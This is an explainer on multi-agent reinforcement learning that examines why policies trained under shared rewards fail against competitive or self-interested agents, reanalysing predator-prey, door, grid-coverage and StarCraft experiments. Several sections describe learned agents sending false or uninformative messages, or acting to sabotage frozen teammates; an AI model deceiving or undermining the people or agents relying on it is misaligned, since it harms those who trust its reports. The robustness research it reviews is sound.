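# Why cooperatively trained multi-agent policies fail against competitive opponents

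## What do cooperative, competitive and mixed objectives mean for learning agents?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is a program that observes part of its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number representing how good the result was. A training algorithm adjusts the program to make actions that led to high reward more likely. The agents might drive cars at a junction, control robots in a factory or play a video game.

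Agents that learn together on one shared reward can become very good at a task, partly because each learns to depend on the others' actions and messages. That dependence becomes a weakness when the others no longer gain from the agent's success. In *The Power in Communication* (Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi, 2024), a team had a success rate of 1.0 in the cooperative setting it had trained in and 0.0 in a competitive one, with the message channel open in both. The possible causes of such a drop depend on what "competitive" means, and researchers use the word for several different changes.

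### The game and the policy

The usual model is the partially observable Markov game, which Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, define for N agents. At every moment the game is in some state s, a full description of the situation. Agent i does not see s. It receives an observation oᵢ, usually a small part of s, and picks an action aᵢ. A transition function T takes the state and everyone's actions and gives the probabilities of the next state. Agent i then collects its own reward rᵢ. Its return is the sum of its rewards over one play of the game, where a discount factor γ of at most 1 can make later rewards count for less:

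Rᵢ = Σₜ γᵗ · rᵢ(t)

An agent's policy πᵢ, here usually a neural network, gives a probability πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) to each action aᵢ when the agent observes oᵢ. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average of Rᵢ over all the randomness in the game. That average also depends on what the other agents do, so a policy's expected return is defined only for a given set of other agents' policies.

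The predator-prey task in *Learning When to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018) is an example. In the version that Piazza and colleagues use, three predators have 20 time steps to find a prey on a 5×5 grid. The state consists of the positions of all the predators and the prey. Each predator observes only its own square and the eight around it, and can move in four directions or stay put. In Singh and colleagues' reward scheme, a predator loses 0.05 at every step until it reaches the prey, then earns a positive reward at every step after that.

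Predators with such limited vision do better if they can communicate. Piazza and colleagues therefore add a set of messages to the game, and the receiver's policy becomes π(aᵢ | oᵢ, mⱼ), where mⱼ is the message from agent j. In IC3Net, which Singh and colleagues introduced, the agents learn what messages mean during training. Each agent runs a network whose hidden state serves as memory from one step to the next, and a learned gate either passes that state to the other agents or blocks it. The receiver averages the other agents' gated states, applies a learned linear transformation, adds the result to its own encoded observation, updates its hidden state from the sum and chooses its action. Messages and observations therefore enter the network at the same point. The network may learn to distinguish them, but only if doing so increases reward during training.

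Sending messages like these doesn't reduce the sender's reward or commit it to any action, and a predator cannot check a report about the far corner without walking there. Game theorists call this cheap talk. Piazza and colleagues call communication misaligned when it lowers the receiver's performance, even if the sender made an honest mistake.

Under a cooperative reward, all agents gain and lose together. In the simplest form, the environment sends the same number to every agent, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that the word "optimal" is unambiguous only in this setting. A known drawback of shared reward is that it does not show which agent earned it. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) mentions the "lazy" agents that can result.

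Self-play means training an agent with copies of itself or with agents that learn alongside it. (Willis and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for agents that share one set of network parameters.) Self-play determines which agents are present during training, but not what they are rewarded for. A board game program can learn by self-play against opponents, whose interests conflict with its own, and a predator can learn by self-play with partners, whose interests agree with its own. In both cases, the agent never trains with agents from outside its own training run unless the designer adds them.

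### A dial from shared to opposed interests

Between shared and opposed rewards there is a continuum, and for two agents one number can mark the position on it. Let the agents have raw rewards r₁ and r₂, and train them on

u₁ = r₁ + a·r₂ and u₂ = r₂ + a·r₁

The idea is much older than reinforcement learning. Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, traces the weight to Edgeworth's "coefficient of effective sympathy" of 1881, and calls a positive weight altruism, a zero weight selfishness and a negative weight spite. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, fitted a similar weight to people's behaviour in bargaining games and kept it between −1 and 1, so that nobody cares more about others than about themselves.

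With a = 1, both agents train on r₁ + r₂ and the reward is fully shared. With a = 0, each agent maximises its own reward and ignores the other's, which makes it self-interested. With a = −1 for both agents, u₁ = r₁ − r₂ and u₂ = r₂ − r₁, so u₂ = −u₁. One side's gain is then exactly the other side's loss, and the game is zero-sum whatever the raw rewards were. Rearranging the first formula shows what the dial does in between:

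u₁ = (1 + a)·(r₁ + r₂)/2 + (1 − a)·(r₁ − r₂)/2

The first term represents the agents' common interest and the second their conflicting interest. As *a* decreases from 1 to −1, the common part shrinks to zero and the conflicting part grows. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) proves a more detailed result of this type, that every one-shot game in table form splits into four components, including a common-interest game and a zero-sum game.

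The game is zero-sum only if both agents give the other's reward a weight of −1. If the first agent's weight is −1 and the second's is 0, their rewards add up to r₁. The weight also depends on the units of reward, as Levine points out, so −1 means little unless both agents' rewards are on a comparable scale. If the raw rewards are identical, r₁ = r₂ = r, and both agents use weight a, each receives (1 + a)·r. Any weight above −1 then only rescales the rewards, and at −1 both agents receive zero. To turn a purely shared reward into a contest, an experimenter has to make a different change, such as reversing the sign of one agent's reward.

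In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) in effect varied this weight in the video game Pong, in which two paddles bat a ball back and forth. If the player who misses the ball gets a raw reward of −1 and the other player gets 0, then with weight a, the player who gets the ball past the other receives −a. Tampuu and colleagues trained agents at nine settings of that reward, six of which appear here.

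| Weight a | Reward for getting the ball past the other player | Paddle bounces per point | Frames before a serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shared) | −1 | 655 ± 543 | 393 |
| 0.75 | −0.75 | 410 ± 535 | 592 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 6.2 | 433 |
| 0 (selfish) | 0 | 4.3 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 6.9 | 148 |
| −1 (zero-sum) | 1 | 7.2 | 114 |

Agents with a fully shared reward sometimes learned to bat the ball horizontally along the upper edge indefinitely, which explains the huge average and spread. Each setting was tested in only ten games, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But nearly all of the long rallies disappeared between a = 0.75 and a = 0.5, and the shortest came at a = 0, so intermediate settings clearly did not produce intermediate behaviour. Agents also avoided putting the ball back into play when scoring earned them nothing or a negative reward, since play could only lower their total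 reward.

Under a mixed objective, agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) argues that the overwhelming majority of situations contain some common interest, even among simple two-player games, and criticizes reinforcement learning research for concentrating on two-player zero-sum ones. Willis and colleagues study a mixed example called Commons Harvest, in which agents collect apples that grow back faster the more of them remain. A patch that is stripped bare never recovers. Each agent was trained only on the apples it collected itself. Groups of two to four kept the patches alive in all five training runs, while in groups of five to seven the harvest collapsed and everyone ended up worse off. The agents' self-interest caused this damage even though none of them earned anything by hurting another.

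Willis and colleagues then had each agent keep a share s of its reward and split the rest equally among the others. With two agents, this is equivalent to each agent weighting the other's reward by a = (1 − s)/s relative to its own. As s falls from 1 to one half, the objectives go from selfish to fully shared. They never become spiteful for any s between 0 and 1, because that would require a negative a.

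### What a "sign flip" can mean

At least three different changes could be described as flipping the objective's sign to move from cooperation to competition, and one of them is trivial.

If the experimenter multiplies the shared reward by −1, every joint policy with an expected return of J now has an expected return of −J, so by definition the best joint policy becomes the worst. The predators that find the prey fastest now score worst because they are penalized for finding it, though they are still just as good at finding it.

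A cooperative task can be made competitive by reversing the other agents' rewards and leaving the agent's own reward unchanged. Piazza and colleagues do this in Red-Door-Blue-Door, a task where a blue agent must time the opening of its door to fit a red agent's actions, and a separate messenger tells blue whether red is adversarial. Red and blue share a reward in the cooperative version, but in the competitive version red and the messenger receive the negative of blue's reward, so blue plays a zero-sum game against both.

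Cooperative and competitive objectives differ in whether another agent's success raises or lowers one's own reward. In Singh and colleagues' predator-prey task, each of the n predators on the prey receives 0.05·n per step in the cooperative setting, 0.05 in the mixed setting and 0.05/n in the competitive one. When a second predator reaches the prey, the first one's reward per step rises from 0.05 to 0.10 in the cooperative setting, stays the same in the mixed setting and falls to 0.025 in the competitive one. Predators are rewarded for reaching the prey in all three settings.

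Even the competitive predators are not in a zero-sum game. The newcomer goes from losing 0.05 a step to earning 0.025, a gain of 0.075, while the first predator loses only 0.025. Singh and colleagues also say that the setting is not fully adversarial, because predators that share information early can find the prey sooner. So "competitive" describes a strict zero-sum game in the door task but a mixed objective on the grid.

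The interesting cases are those where the other agents' rewards are reversed or the other agents switch from helping the agent to harming it. In both, the agent's original task is still worth doing, but whether the agent can still do it alongside them is an open question.

### A new reward does not change a frozen policy

Reward affects a policy only through training. In the method of Lowe and colleagues, a second network called the critic estimates the return that follows each action, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates. After training, only the policies run. A frozen policy, which no longer learns, receives the observation, the incoming messages and its own memory as inputs, but not the reward unless a designer adds it.

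The formula for the probability of a whole course of play makes the point. For two agents without messages or memory it is the probability of the first state, multiplied at each time step by

π₁(a₁ | o₁) · π₂(a₂ | o₂) · T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

where s′ is the next state. No r appears in it. If every policy is frozen, a new reward assigns new scores to the same games. Take three predators that learned under the cooperative reward, freeze them, and switch to the competitive one. They walk to the same squares and send the same messages as before. Once all three stand on the prey, each earns about 0.017 per step where it used to earn 0.15, but the share of games in which they find the prey does not move.

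If "success" means the same thing in both tests, a new reward alone therefore cannot lower it from 1.0 to 0.0. The other agents' behaviour, their messages or the policies' observations must also have changed.

Most commonly, the other agents are retrained under their new rewards. *Large Language Models as Agents in Two-Player Games* (2024) describes the other player's policy, when fixed, as part of the environment in which the first player acts. Replacing that policy therefore changes the first player's environment, even if the grid, the doors and the rules are the same, because the same action in the same state now leads to different next states with different probabilities. A policy that earned 1.0 among partners may earn much less in the new environment. However well it scored with partners, its score can fall as far as its guaranteed value, which is the least it can earn whatever the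 others do.

A policy can also respond to a changed objective without retraining if the agent's observations indicate the change. In Red-Door-Blue-Door, the red agent observes a flag showing which side it is on, so a policy that has learned to use the flag can behave differently as soon as it changes.

In the Pong and apple experiments, every agent kept learning under each new reward, so the results show how agents behave after they have had time to adapt to their interests. They do not show what happens to an agent whose policy is frozen. If its former partners have retrained as opponents, that agent still acts as it learned to when they were on its side.

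## What happened when cooperatively trained agents were tested in a competitive setting?

The fall from 1.0 to 0.0 comes from a small experiment with three predators on a 5×5 grid, in which the predators failed in every competitive game. The damage appeared much smaller in Red-Door-Blue-Door, where the cooperatively trained agent lost about a quarter of what it could have earned against an opponent. *Robust Coordination under Misaligned Communication via Power Regularization* (Piazza, Karimi and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) reports both results, which are unchanged from the paper's earlier version, *The Power in Communication*.

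### Three predators with the channel open

Piazza and colleagues trained the predators with IC3Net for 2,000 epochs, or rounds of training, under the cooperative reward. They kept the gate on each agent's messages open throughout, so the predators never had to manage without messages. Singh and colleagues had suggested this for cooperative tasks, because agents there almost always communicate anyway and learn faster if they don't also have to train the gate. Piazza and colleagues then ran 1,000 test games per condition. The success rates were:

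| Reward | Messages on | Messages off |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 1.0 | 0.84 |
| Competitive | 0.0 | not reported |

The 1.0 is a training result, while the 0.84 and the 0.0 come from the tests.

With the channel closed, the predators failed in 16% of games even though no agent's interests had changed. Missing information probably explains some of that loss. In the mixed setting, on a grid of the same size, Singh and colleagues found that three IC3Net predators took 8.9 steps on average to finish a game, while predators trained without communication took 16.5. Makaske (2022), in *Vision and Communication in Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reran the IC3Net experiment with the public code and got 9.23 steps, so the IC3Net figure seems easy to reproduce.

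The rest of the loss may come from unfamiliar input. When the channel is closed, IC3Net adds a vector of zeros to the encoded observation instead of a message, and these predators never trained with a closed channel. A team that sometimes trained with the channel closed might have scored higher than 0.84 without knowing any more about where the prey was.

The predators could also see further than in the standard version of the task. Piazza and colleagues used vision 1, which lets a predator see its own square and the eight around it. The public code for IC3Net includes a command for an "easy" game with the same number of predators, grid size, step limit and number of training epochs, but it sets vision to 0, so a predator notices the prey only when they are on the same square.

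Because of that difference, a predator can solve the task alone. From row 2, column 2, it sees the 3×3 block of squares around it. Views from (2,4), (4,4) and (4,2) cover the rest of the grid. From any starting position, the nearest of these four lookouts is at most two steps away. Visiting the other three takes six more steps, and reaching the prey once it is in view takes at most two. The prey does not move, so a predator that ignored every message could always reach it within 10 steps, which is half the limit.

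The other predators also cannot prevent this, because several of them can stand on the same square. A predator could therefore have achieved a success rate of 1.0 regardless of the others' actions or messages. The policy the predators had learned succeeds every time among cooperating partners, but it does not guarantee success when the others compete.

### What the competitive reward changes

The reward in this test comes from Singh and colleagues. If n predators are on the prey, each of them earns

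r = 0.05 · n^λ

per step, where λ is 1 in the cooperative setting, 0 in the mixed setting and −1 in the competitive one. The table gives the reward per predator, with the total for all predators on the prey in brackets.

| Predators on the prey | Cooperative | Mixed | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.05 (0.05) |
| 2 | 0.10 (0.20) | 0.05 (0.10) | 0.025 (0.05) |
| 3 | 0.15 (0.45) | 0.05 (0.15) | 0.017 (0.05) |

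The cooperative and competitive settings differ in the sign of an exponent in the reward, not the sign of the reward itself. Competitive predators that reach the prey split a fixed 0.05 per step, however many arrive, whereas the cooperative total grows with the square of their number. A competitive predator gets more reward at the prey if the others stay away, but it still has an incentive to get there, because it loses 0.05 for every step that it hasn't.

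Singh and colleagues describe these rewards in words and also print one formula for all three settings, but the formula doesn't match the description. It has an extra factor of |λ|, which equals 1 in the cooperative and competitive settings but 0 in the mixed one, so a predator on the prey in the mixed setting would earn nothing instead of 0.05. The formula also uses an indicator δ for whether a predator has found the prey, and the rewards come out right only if δ = 1 means that it has not. With that reading, the formula gives the same competitive reward as the description, but anyone who programmed the mixed setting from the formula would end up with a different task.

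The choice of reward has a large effect on the returns from identical play. Suppose all three predators reach the prey after 7 steps and stay there for the remaining 13. Under the cooperative reward, each has a return of

13 × 0.15 − 7 × 0.05 = 1.60

which is close to the average of 1.57 that Singh and colleagues report for IC3Net predators in the cooperative game on a 5×5 grid. Under the competitive reward, the same play gives each predator

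13 × 0.05/3 − 7 × 0.05 ≈ −0.13

All three predators found the prey with plenty of time left, though the returns alone might make it look as if the team had stopped working. Success rate is a better measure for comparing the two settings, if success is defined the same way in both.

### Where could a score of exactly zero come from?

A new reward alone does not change what frozen predators do, so the competitive test must also have differed in the predators' inputs, some of the policies, or the definition of success. Piazza and colleagues don't say which, or exactly how they counted a success.

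Zero is a surprisingly low score. By a rough calculation, a predator moving at random would reach the prey within 20 steps about one time in four. With three random predators, at least one would reach it in more than half of all games, and all three would in one or two games out of a hundred. Even if success required all three, random predators should succeed more than ten times in 1,000 games. Predators that only lacked the skills for a competitive game would therefore have succeeded occasionally.

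Piazza and colleagues explain the result by saying that agents trained to communicate all the time under cooperation may not know how to complete the task under competition. The 0.84 is hard to reconcile with that explanation, because the same predators usually completed the task when the channel was closed, and completing it requires walking to the prey in both settings.

A scoring error is unlikely to explain the zero, because predators trained with CPR scored 1.0 in the same competitive test. If one program scored both groups, it could record successes under the competitive reward. It also probably didn't require a positive return for a success. The play in the example above would not meet that requirement, but neither would a predator that starts far from the prey and shares it with two others, so the CPR group could hardly have scored 1.0 under it. An error that affected only one group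 is still possible, but there is no sign of one in the reported numbers.

Piazza and colleagues might have tested cooperatively trained predators alongside others trained under the competitive reward. Whether this could produce a success rate of zero depends on the definition of success. Singh and colleagues describe a game as running until all the predators have reached the prey or time runs out, so the natural definition is that all three arrive. A competitor could then cause a failure by misleading one of the others. If one arrival were enough, a success rate of zero would be very unlikely, because each competitor would still be trying to reach the prey.

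**Misleading messages.** An experimenter could also leave the predators as they were and replace the messages they receive. The architecture of IC3Net makes it possible, at least in principle, for this to do great harm. Write e(o) for a predator's encoded observation and c for the incoming message. The rest of the network receives only the sum e(o) + c. If the message happens to be

c = e(o′) − e(o)

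the sum is e(o′), which is exactly the input the predator would get if it observed o′ and received no message. A predator right beside the prey could then act as if the neighbouring square were empty.

IC3Net computes c from the average of the other agents' hidden states, which restricts the values c can take, so not every misleading message is possible. With three predators, each sender contributes only half of the average, so one honest partner would dilute the messages of one dishonest opponent. The published success rates don't show whether sufficiently harmful messages existed for this team. But misleading messages could push the score below that of random movement, which silence evidently did not do.

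Singh and colleagues also ran a version of the game in which the prey could communicate and earned 0.05 per step until a predator reached it. This prey opposes all three predators and has good reason to mislead them. If the prey in the competitive test could send messages, it would be a more plausible source of trouble than the predators, whose interests conflict only in part.

Misleading messages, whoever sent them, seem the most likely explanation for the complete failure, because silence led the team to lose only 16% of its games and no predator can physically block another. However, predators can also see each other at close range and might have reacted badly to others in unfamiliar places. Another reason for caution is that, in the first version of the paper, Piazza and colleagues explicitly label the messages in the door test as adversarial, but describe the competitive predator test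 only as one in which the agents always communicate.

The table of success rates has no result for the same test with the messages off. A success rate near 0.84 would mean that the messages caused almost all of the damage, while a rate near zero would point to the other agents' behaviour or to the scoring. Running the test would require another 1,000 games but no new training.

Zero successes in 1,000 independent games implies, with 95% confidence, that the tested team's true success rate was below about 0.3%. But if Piazza and colleagues trained only one team, the games are evidence only about that team. Training starts from random network weights, and a second run might produce predators that rely less on messages. Piazza and colleagues report no spread across training runs for this task. Singh and colleagues trained five times on each of their tasks, and in one StarCraft exploration task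 IC3Net won 64.2% of games, with a spread of 17.7 percentage points. The spread in their small predator-prey game was only 0.02 steps, but they measured it among agents that had trained together. Teams that are equally fast with their own partners can still react differently to a misleading message.

The 0.0 result is good evidence that a policy with a perfect cooperative record can fail completely while its message channel remains open, but poor evidence of how often cooperative training produces such policies. It also cannot separate the effect of competitive interests from the effect of whatever messages the predators received.

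### The door task and its lower ceiling

Red-Door-Blue-Door is easier to interpret because Piazza and colleagues specify that blue's opponents are the red agent and the messenger. They trained the agents for 100,000 time steps with MAPPO, a common algorithm for training several agents together, and tested them in 1,000 games.

A game begins with one step for messages. If it ends successfully at step t, blue's reward is

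r = 1/(t − 1)

A game is therefore worth 1 if it ends at step 2, 1/2 at step 3, and 1/3 at step 4. If the agents use all 50 steps allowed after the message, blue receives −1, which discourages it from waiting forever.

In the cooperative solution, blue opens its door immediately and relies on red to open its own at the same time. The game then ends at step 2, the earliest possible finish, and blue earns 1. A competing red agent has no reason to open its door, since it loses a point for every point blue earns. Blue can protect itself by waiting one step and acting on the state of the door, which it observes directly, instead of on the message. It can then finish at step 3 at the earliest, for a reward of 1/2.

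| Blue's training | Setting where Piazza and colleagues measured it | Accuracy of the messenger | Steps | Blue's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 1.000 | 2.00 | 1.000 |
| Competitive, without adversarial messages | Competitive | 0.925 | 3.01 | 0.475 |
| Competitive, with adversarial messages | Competitive | 0.411 | 3.00 | 0.499 |
| Cooperative | Competitive, with adversarial messages | not reported | 3.64 | 0.368 |

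Blue earned 0.368 against an opposed red agent after training with partners, compared with 0.499 when it trained against the opponents it would face, a result Piazza and colleagues label the ideal. Training with partners therefore reduced what blue earned by 0.131, or about 26%. Piazza and colleagues describe the result as a collapse from 1.0 to 0.368, but no training method could be expected to keep blue at 1.0, because the opposed red agent has changed the game.

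So roughly four fifths of the total drop of 0.632 comes from playing a harder game, and one fifth from playing it with a policy learned under cooperation. We can't make the same comparison for the predators, because Piazza and colleagues report no success rate for a team trained under the competitive reward from the start. This omission matters less on the grid, because even a lone predator can always reach the prey there.

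Truthful messages did not raise the score blue could reach. When blue trained against an opposed red agent with a messenger that was right 92.5% of the time, it still needed three steps and earned 0.475. This is slightly below the 0.499 it earned with the adversarial messenger, but the difference probably means little, since Piazza and colleagues report a spread of 0.020 for the 0.499 and do not report one for the 0.475. In both cases blue lost a step because red was no longer a partner, and knowing this in advance did not help.

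The reward formula also makes a short delay look severe, because one extra step halves blue's reward even though 50 steps are available. In the competitive test, the blue agent trained with partners took 3.64 steps on average, and the one trained against opponents took 3.00. If every game had ended successfully, an average of 3.64 steps would give an average reward of at least 1/2.64, or 0.379. The reported 0.368 is slightly lower, so at least some games must have earned less than the formula gives for a successful finish, but delay could account for most of the loss.

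Blue also seems never to have become stuck. Piazza and colleagues report an average of 3.64 steps, with a spread of 0.933. If that spread is a standard deviation, none of the 1,000 games lasted the full 50 steps, because even one such game would have raised it above 1.4. The blue agent that had learned to trust the messenger was slower against opponents and may sometimes have failed, but it was not helpless, as the predators were.

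An agent that keeps learning can adapt to false messages. If every message were false, blue could learn to assume the opposite and would be as well informed as before. An adversary does better by making its messages uninformative, and the adversarial messenger that learned alongside blue was right 41.1% of the time, not far from guessing. A frozen blue agent continues to treat each message as it did when the messenger was always right, so even a messenger that is always wrong can keep misleading it. Piazza and colleagues do not report the messenger's accuracy in the final test, so it is unclear how many false messages it took to slow blue down by two thirds of a step.

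## How much harm does a self-interested agent do to a team that trusts it?

The study in which the predators scored 0.0 did not test the same game with messages turned off. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) had made that kind of comparison four years earlier in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They added a self-interested agent to a cooperative team whose policies were frozen, and the team lost far more when the newcomer could send messages than when it could not.

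Blumenkamp and Prorok first trained a team to maximise the sum of all its members' rewards, which corresponds to a weight of 1 on the scale from shared to opposed interests. They then froze the team, replaced one member with a newcomer and let only the newcomer learn. The newcomer has a weight of 0, so it earns nothing from hurting the team as such.

### The same team with and without the newcomer's messages

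Blumenkamp and Prorok used three grid tasks. In the coverage task, six agents explore a 24×24 grid with obstacles on 40% of its squares, and an agent earns 1 for entering a square that no agent has visited. In split coverage, a wall with a single gap divides the grid. The agents start in the left half but earn rewards only for squares in the right half. In path planning, 16 agents move around a 12×12 warehouse for 50 time steps, and each earns 1 for every step it spends on its own goal square. Two agents cannot occupy the same square, and since they don't observe each other's positions, they need messages to avoid collisions.

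Each agent's network converts its local observation into a vector and sends it as a message to every agent within range. Receivers add or average the vectors they receive and pass the result on, so information can travel over several hops. Each agent uses learned weights to combine the results from each distance with its own vector, and another network chooses an action from the combination. Messages and the agent's own observation are therefore added together, as in IC3Net. The newcomer has its own weights, so it can encode its observations differently from the rest of the team.

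The table gives the average return per agent over 100 games.

| Task | Team before the newcomer | Team, newcomer sends messages | Team, newcomer silent | Newcomer with messages | Newcomer silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 67.1 | 45.6 | 58.6 | 103.7 | 45.5 |
| Split coverage | 52.9 | 34.8 | 47.5 | 90.9 | 27.6 |
| Path planning | 29.1 | 8.9 | 28.0 | 37.7 | 17.8 |

When the newcomer could send messages, its return was 128% higher in coverage, 229% higher in split coverage and 112% higher in path planning than when it was silent. Each of its teammates earned 22%, 27% and 68% less, respectively. In path planning, even a team with no messages at all averaged 22.4, so the newcomer made a useful channel much worse than having no channel.

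The returns from before the newcomer arrived are harder to compare with the others, because they probably come from teams of five agents, not six. The right half of the split grid has at most 12 × 24 = 288 squares, and each gives a reward only once. Six agents averaging 52.9 would have collected 317, which is more than that maximum, while five would have collected 265. If so, a sixth agent taking some of the squares is enough to explain the drop from 52.9 to 47.5. Comparing a silent newcomer with one that sends messages avoids this problem, because the number of agents is the same in both cases.

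In split coverage, the newcomer and its five teammates earned a combined return of 265 both with and without the newcomer's messages. In the coverage task, they earned 332 with the messages and 339 without them. The messages therefore shifted squares from the team to the newcomer but barely changed how many the whole group covered by the end. One reason may be that the test games lasted long enough for a single agent to visit every rewarded square, so the group could search more slowly and still finish with almost the same total.

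In path planning, by contrast, the messages reduced the group's total from 438 points to 171. The 15 teammates lost about 14 points for every point the newcomer gained. The newcomer only needed a clear route to its own goal, but agents that misjudge each other's routes can block one another for the rest of the game.

These figures may overstate the harm an ordinary outsider could do. In the coverage task, the newcomer trained for 40 million time steps against this one frozen team, twice as long as the team had trained. Its learning algorithm could also calculate how changing its messages would affect its teammates' actions, which an outsider normally couldn't do.

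The gain from messages may be overstated too. Blumenkamp and Prorok appear to have silenced the trained newcomer for the test instead of training a second one without messages. A newcomer trained that way might have earned more than 45.5, 27.6 and 17.8.

### Were the newcomer's messages false?

The agents' messages are vectors of numbers, and it is hard to tell whether one is true, so Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network, an interpreter, to translate them. It learned from the cooperative agents' messages to reconstruct the observation that each message encoded. Its reconstructions were much more accurate for the cooperative agents than for the self-interested agent. In the coverage tasks, the self-interested agent's messages translated into maps that did not match the squares it had covered. In path planning, they translated into the wrong goal.

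A bad translation does not prove that the newcomer's messages misled anyone, because its teammates' networks might have been unable to read its code. Stronger evidence comes from a second interpreter, which Blumenkamp and Prorok trained on a later stage of the network, after an agent has combined all the messages it received. This interpreter could reconstruct each agent's estimate of which squares the whole group had covered. When the newcomer's messages were on, its teammates' estimates contained false information. This evidence comes from example games, so it shows how the messages could do harm but not how often they did harm in this way.

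### When does misleading the team pay?

Blumenkamp and Prorok never rewarded the newcomer for sending false messages. It learned to send them because it could collect the squares its teammates left alone. To check this explanation, they removed the competition by placing the newcomer alone in the left half of a divided grid and the team in the right half, with rewards on both sides. Messages could still cross the divide. The newcomer learned to cover its own half, the team continued to cover the other, and switching the newcomer's messages on or off made no difference to either.

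The team was still frozen and had only ever received messages from partners, so it was no harder to mislead than before, but this newcomer had nothing to gain from the team's mistakes. An agent with a negative weight on the team's reward would have had a reason to mislead it even across the wall.

Altered messages don't always do damage, though. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) changed messages on their way to one agent, and some teams did better under attack than when left alone, probably because they had not been trained well.

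In another experiment, Blumenkamp and Prorok let the team learn again with the newcomer present. The team's average return rose to 60.8 in coverage, 50.8 in split coverage and 27.1 in path planning, close to its level before the newcomer arrived. The newcomer's return fell to 32.9, 10.4 and 5.6, less than it had earned without communicating. The team therefore suffered while its policy was fixed, but neither the channel nor the presence of a self-interested agent made the losses permanent.

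The newcomer seems to have stopped learning while the team adapted to it, since Blumenkamp and Prorok leave training both sides together to future work. The team had therefore learned to cope with only one newcomer's false messages. Another newcomer, or the same one after more training, might have misled the team again.

### More adversaries on the same grid

Piazza and colleagues used the same coverage task to test teams with more than one adversary. The adversaries' purpose was to disrupt the team through the message channel, and all agents sent messages throughout. Without CPR, the cooperative agents scored as follows over 100 games.

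| Adversaries | Cooperators | Cooperators' score | Score per cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 218.82 ± 66.40 | 43.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 93.56 ± 77.53 | 23.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 33.53 ± 39.69 | 11.2 |

The scores appear to be totals for all cooperators, because the score of 218.82 with one adversary is close to the 228 (5 × 45.6) that Blumenkamp and Prorok's team earned with the same line-up.

When the number of adversaries rises from one to three, the cooperators' total score falls by 85%. Part of that drop comes from having three cooperators instead of five, but the score per cooperator still falls by 74%. If six agents shared the roughly 336 squares equally, each would get about 56, so the average cooperator went from 78% of an equal share to 20%.

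Even the scores per cooperator do not isolate the effect of the messages, because each additional adversary also moves around the grid and takes squares that a cooperator might have reached. Piazza and colleagues report no run with silent adversaries, so their results cannot show how much of the damage came from messages and how much from movement. The messages probably account for much of the loss, since a silent newcomer took less than an equal share in Blumenkamp and Prorok's version. However, adversaries trained to disrupt the team may also have moved differently than that newcomer did.

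Piazza and colleagues then ran the same policies in larger teams without retraining them. With 36 agents, the cooperators scored 285.40 when six agents were adversaries, 142.86 when 12 were and 61.89 when 18 were. If the grid was the same size as before, an equal share for 30 cooperators would be about 280, so six adversaries did them no visible harm. The proportion of adversaries seems to matter more than their number, since four cooperators scored less than half of an equal share when two of the six agents were adversaries.

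### Harm through actions alone

A teammate can also ruin a team that exchanges no messages. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) trained five units to fight five computer-controlled ones in the strategy game StarCraft II. During play, each unit acted on its own observations. The researchers then changed one unit's behaviour, left the other four policies unchanged, and ran 500 games per condition.

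| Behaviour of one unit | Average team reward | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| Random actions | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Policy trained to minimise the team's reward | 9.39 | 0% |

Random actions reduced the win rate almost as much as a policy designed to do harm. But a battle is either won or lost, so a moderate loss of strength can turn nearly every win into a defeat. The average reward fell by a little less than half with random actions and by a little more than half with the harmful policy. Lin and colleagues got almost the same result as with the harmful policy when they altered only what the unit observed, without changing its policy.

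The harmful unit usually left its team at the start and hid until the others were nearly beaten, so much of the damage might come simply from four units fighting five. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) provides a rough check. Trained teams of ten marines beat eleven computer-controlled marines almost every time. Yet on another map, a trained team of eleven marines that normally won every game won few or none in tests with corrupted actions. Ten marines were evidently enough to win if they had learned to fight without an eleventh, which the teams of eleven had not.

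*Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (2022) shows how the damage can spread. When one StarCraft unit started to act at random, a teammate also stopped taking sensible actions, although nothing was wrong with that teammate's own policy. Some teams had learned to win by simply attacking, and training gives a team little reason to discover another strategy once a simple one wins. Attacking worked as long as enough units functioned normally, but the teams lost if they kept attacking in the same way after a unit failed.

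A hostile agent can make such mistakes more likely through its movements. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained one marine in a team of ten to harm the other nine, whose policies were frozen. The nine split into two groups that reached the enemy at different times, and they spread their fire over several targets instead of attacking one at a time as they normally would. The adversary did not need to send any messages because the others could observe its position.

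The same method had a more limited effect on real robots. Ten small robots had learned in simulation to gather in one place, and one of them then switched to a harmful policy. It drew only one other robot away from the group, so the team failed to bring everyone together, but the remaining robots still gathered.

Those adversaries aimed to do harm. Savcı (2026), in *Learning to Contest*, studied a case closer to Blumenkamp and Prorok's newcomer, because the agent only wanted as much as possible for itself. In a small abstract game, six agents decide at each of 100 steps whether to claim one unit of a resource or yield it. A lone claimer receives the whole unit. If m agents claim it, with m at least 2, each receives

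(1 − c)/m

where c is the fraction that their conflict wastes. If nobody claims it, the rules give it to the agent that has collected the least so far.

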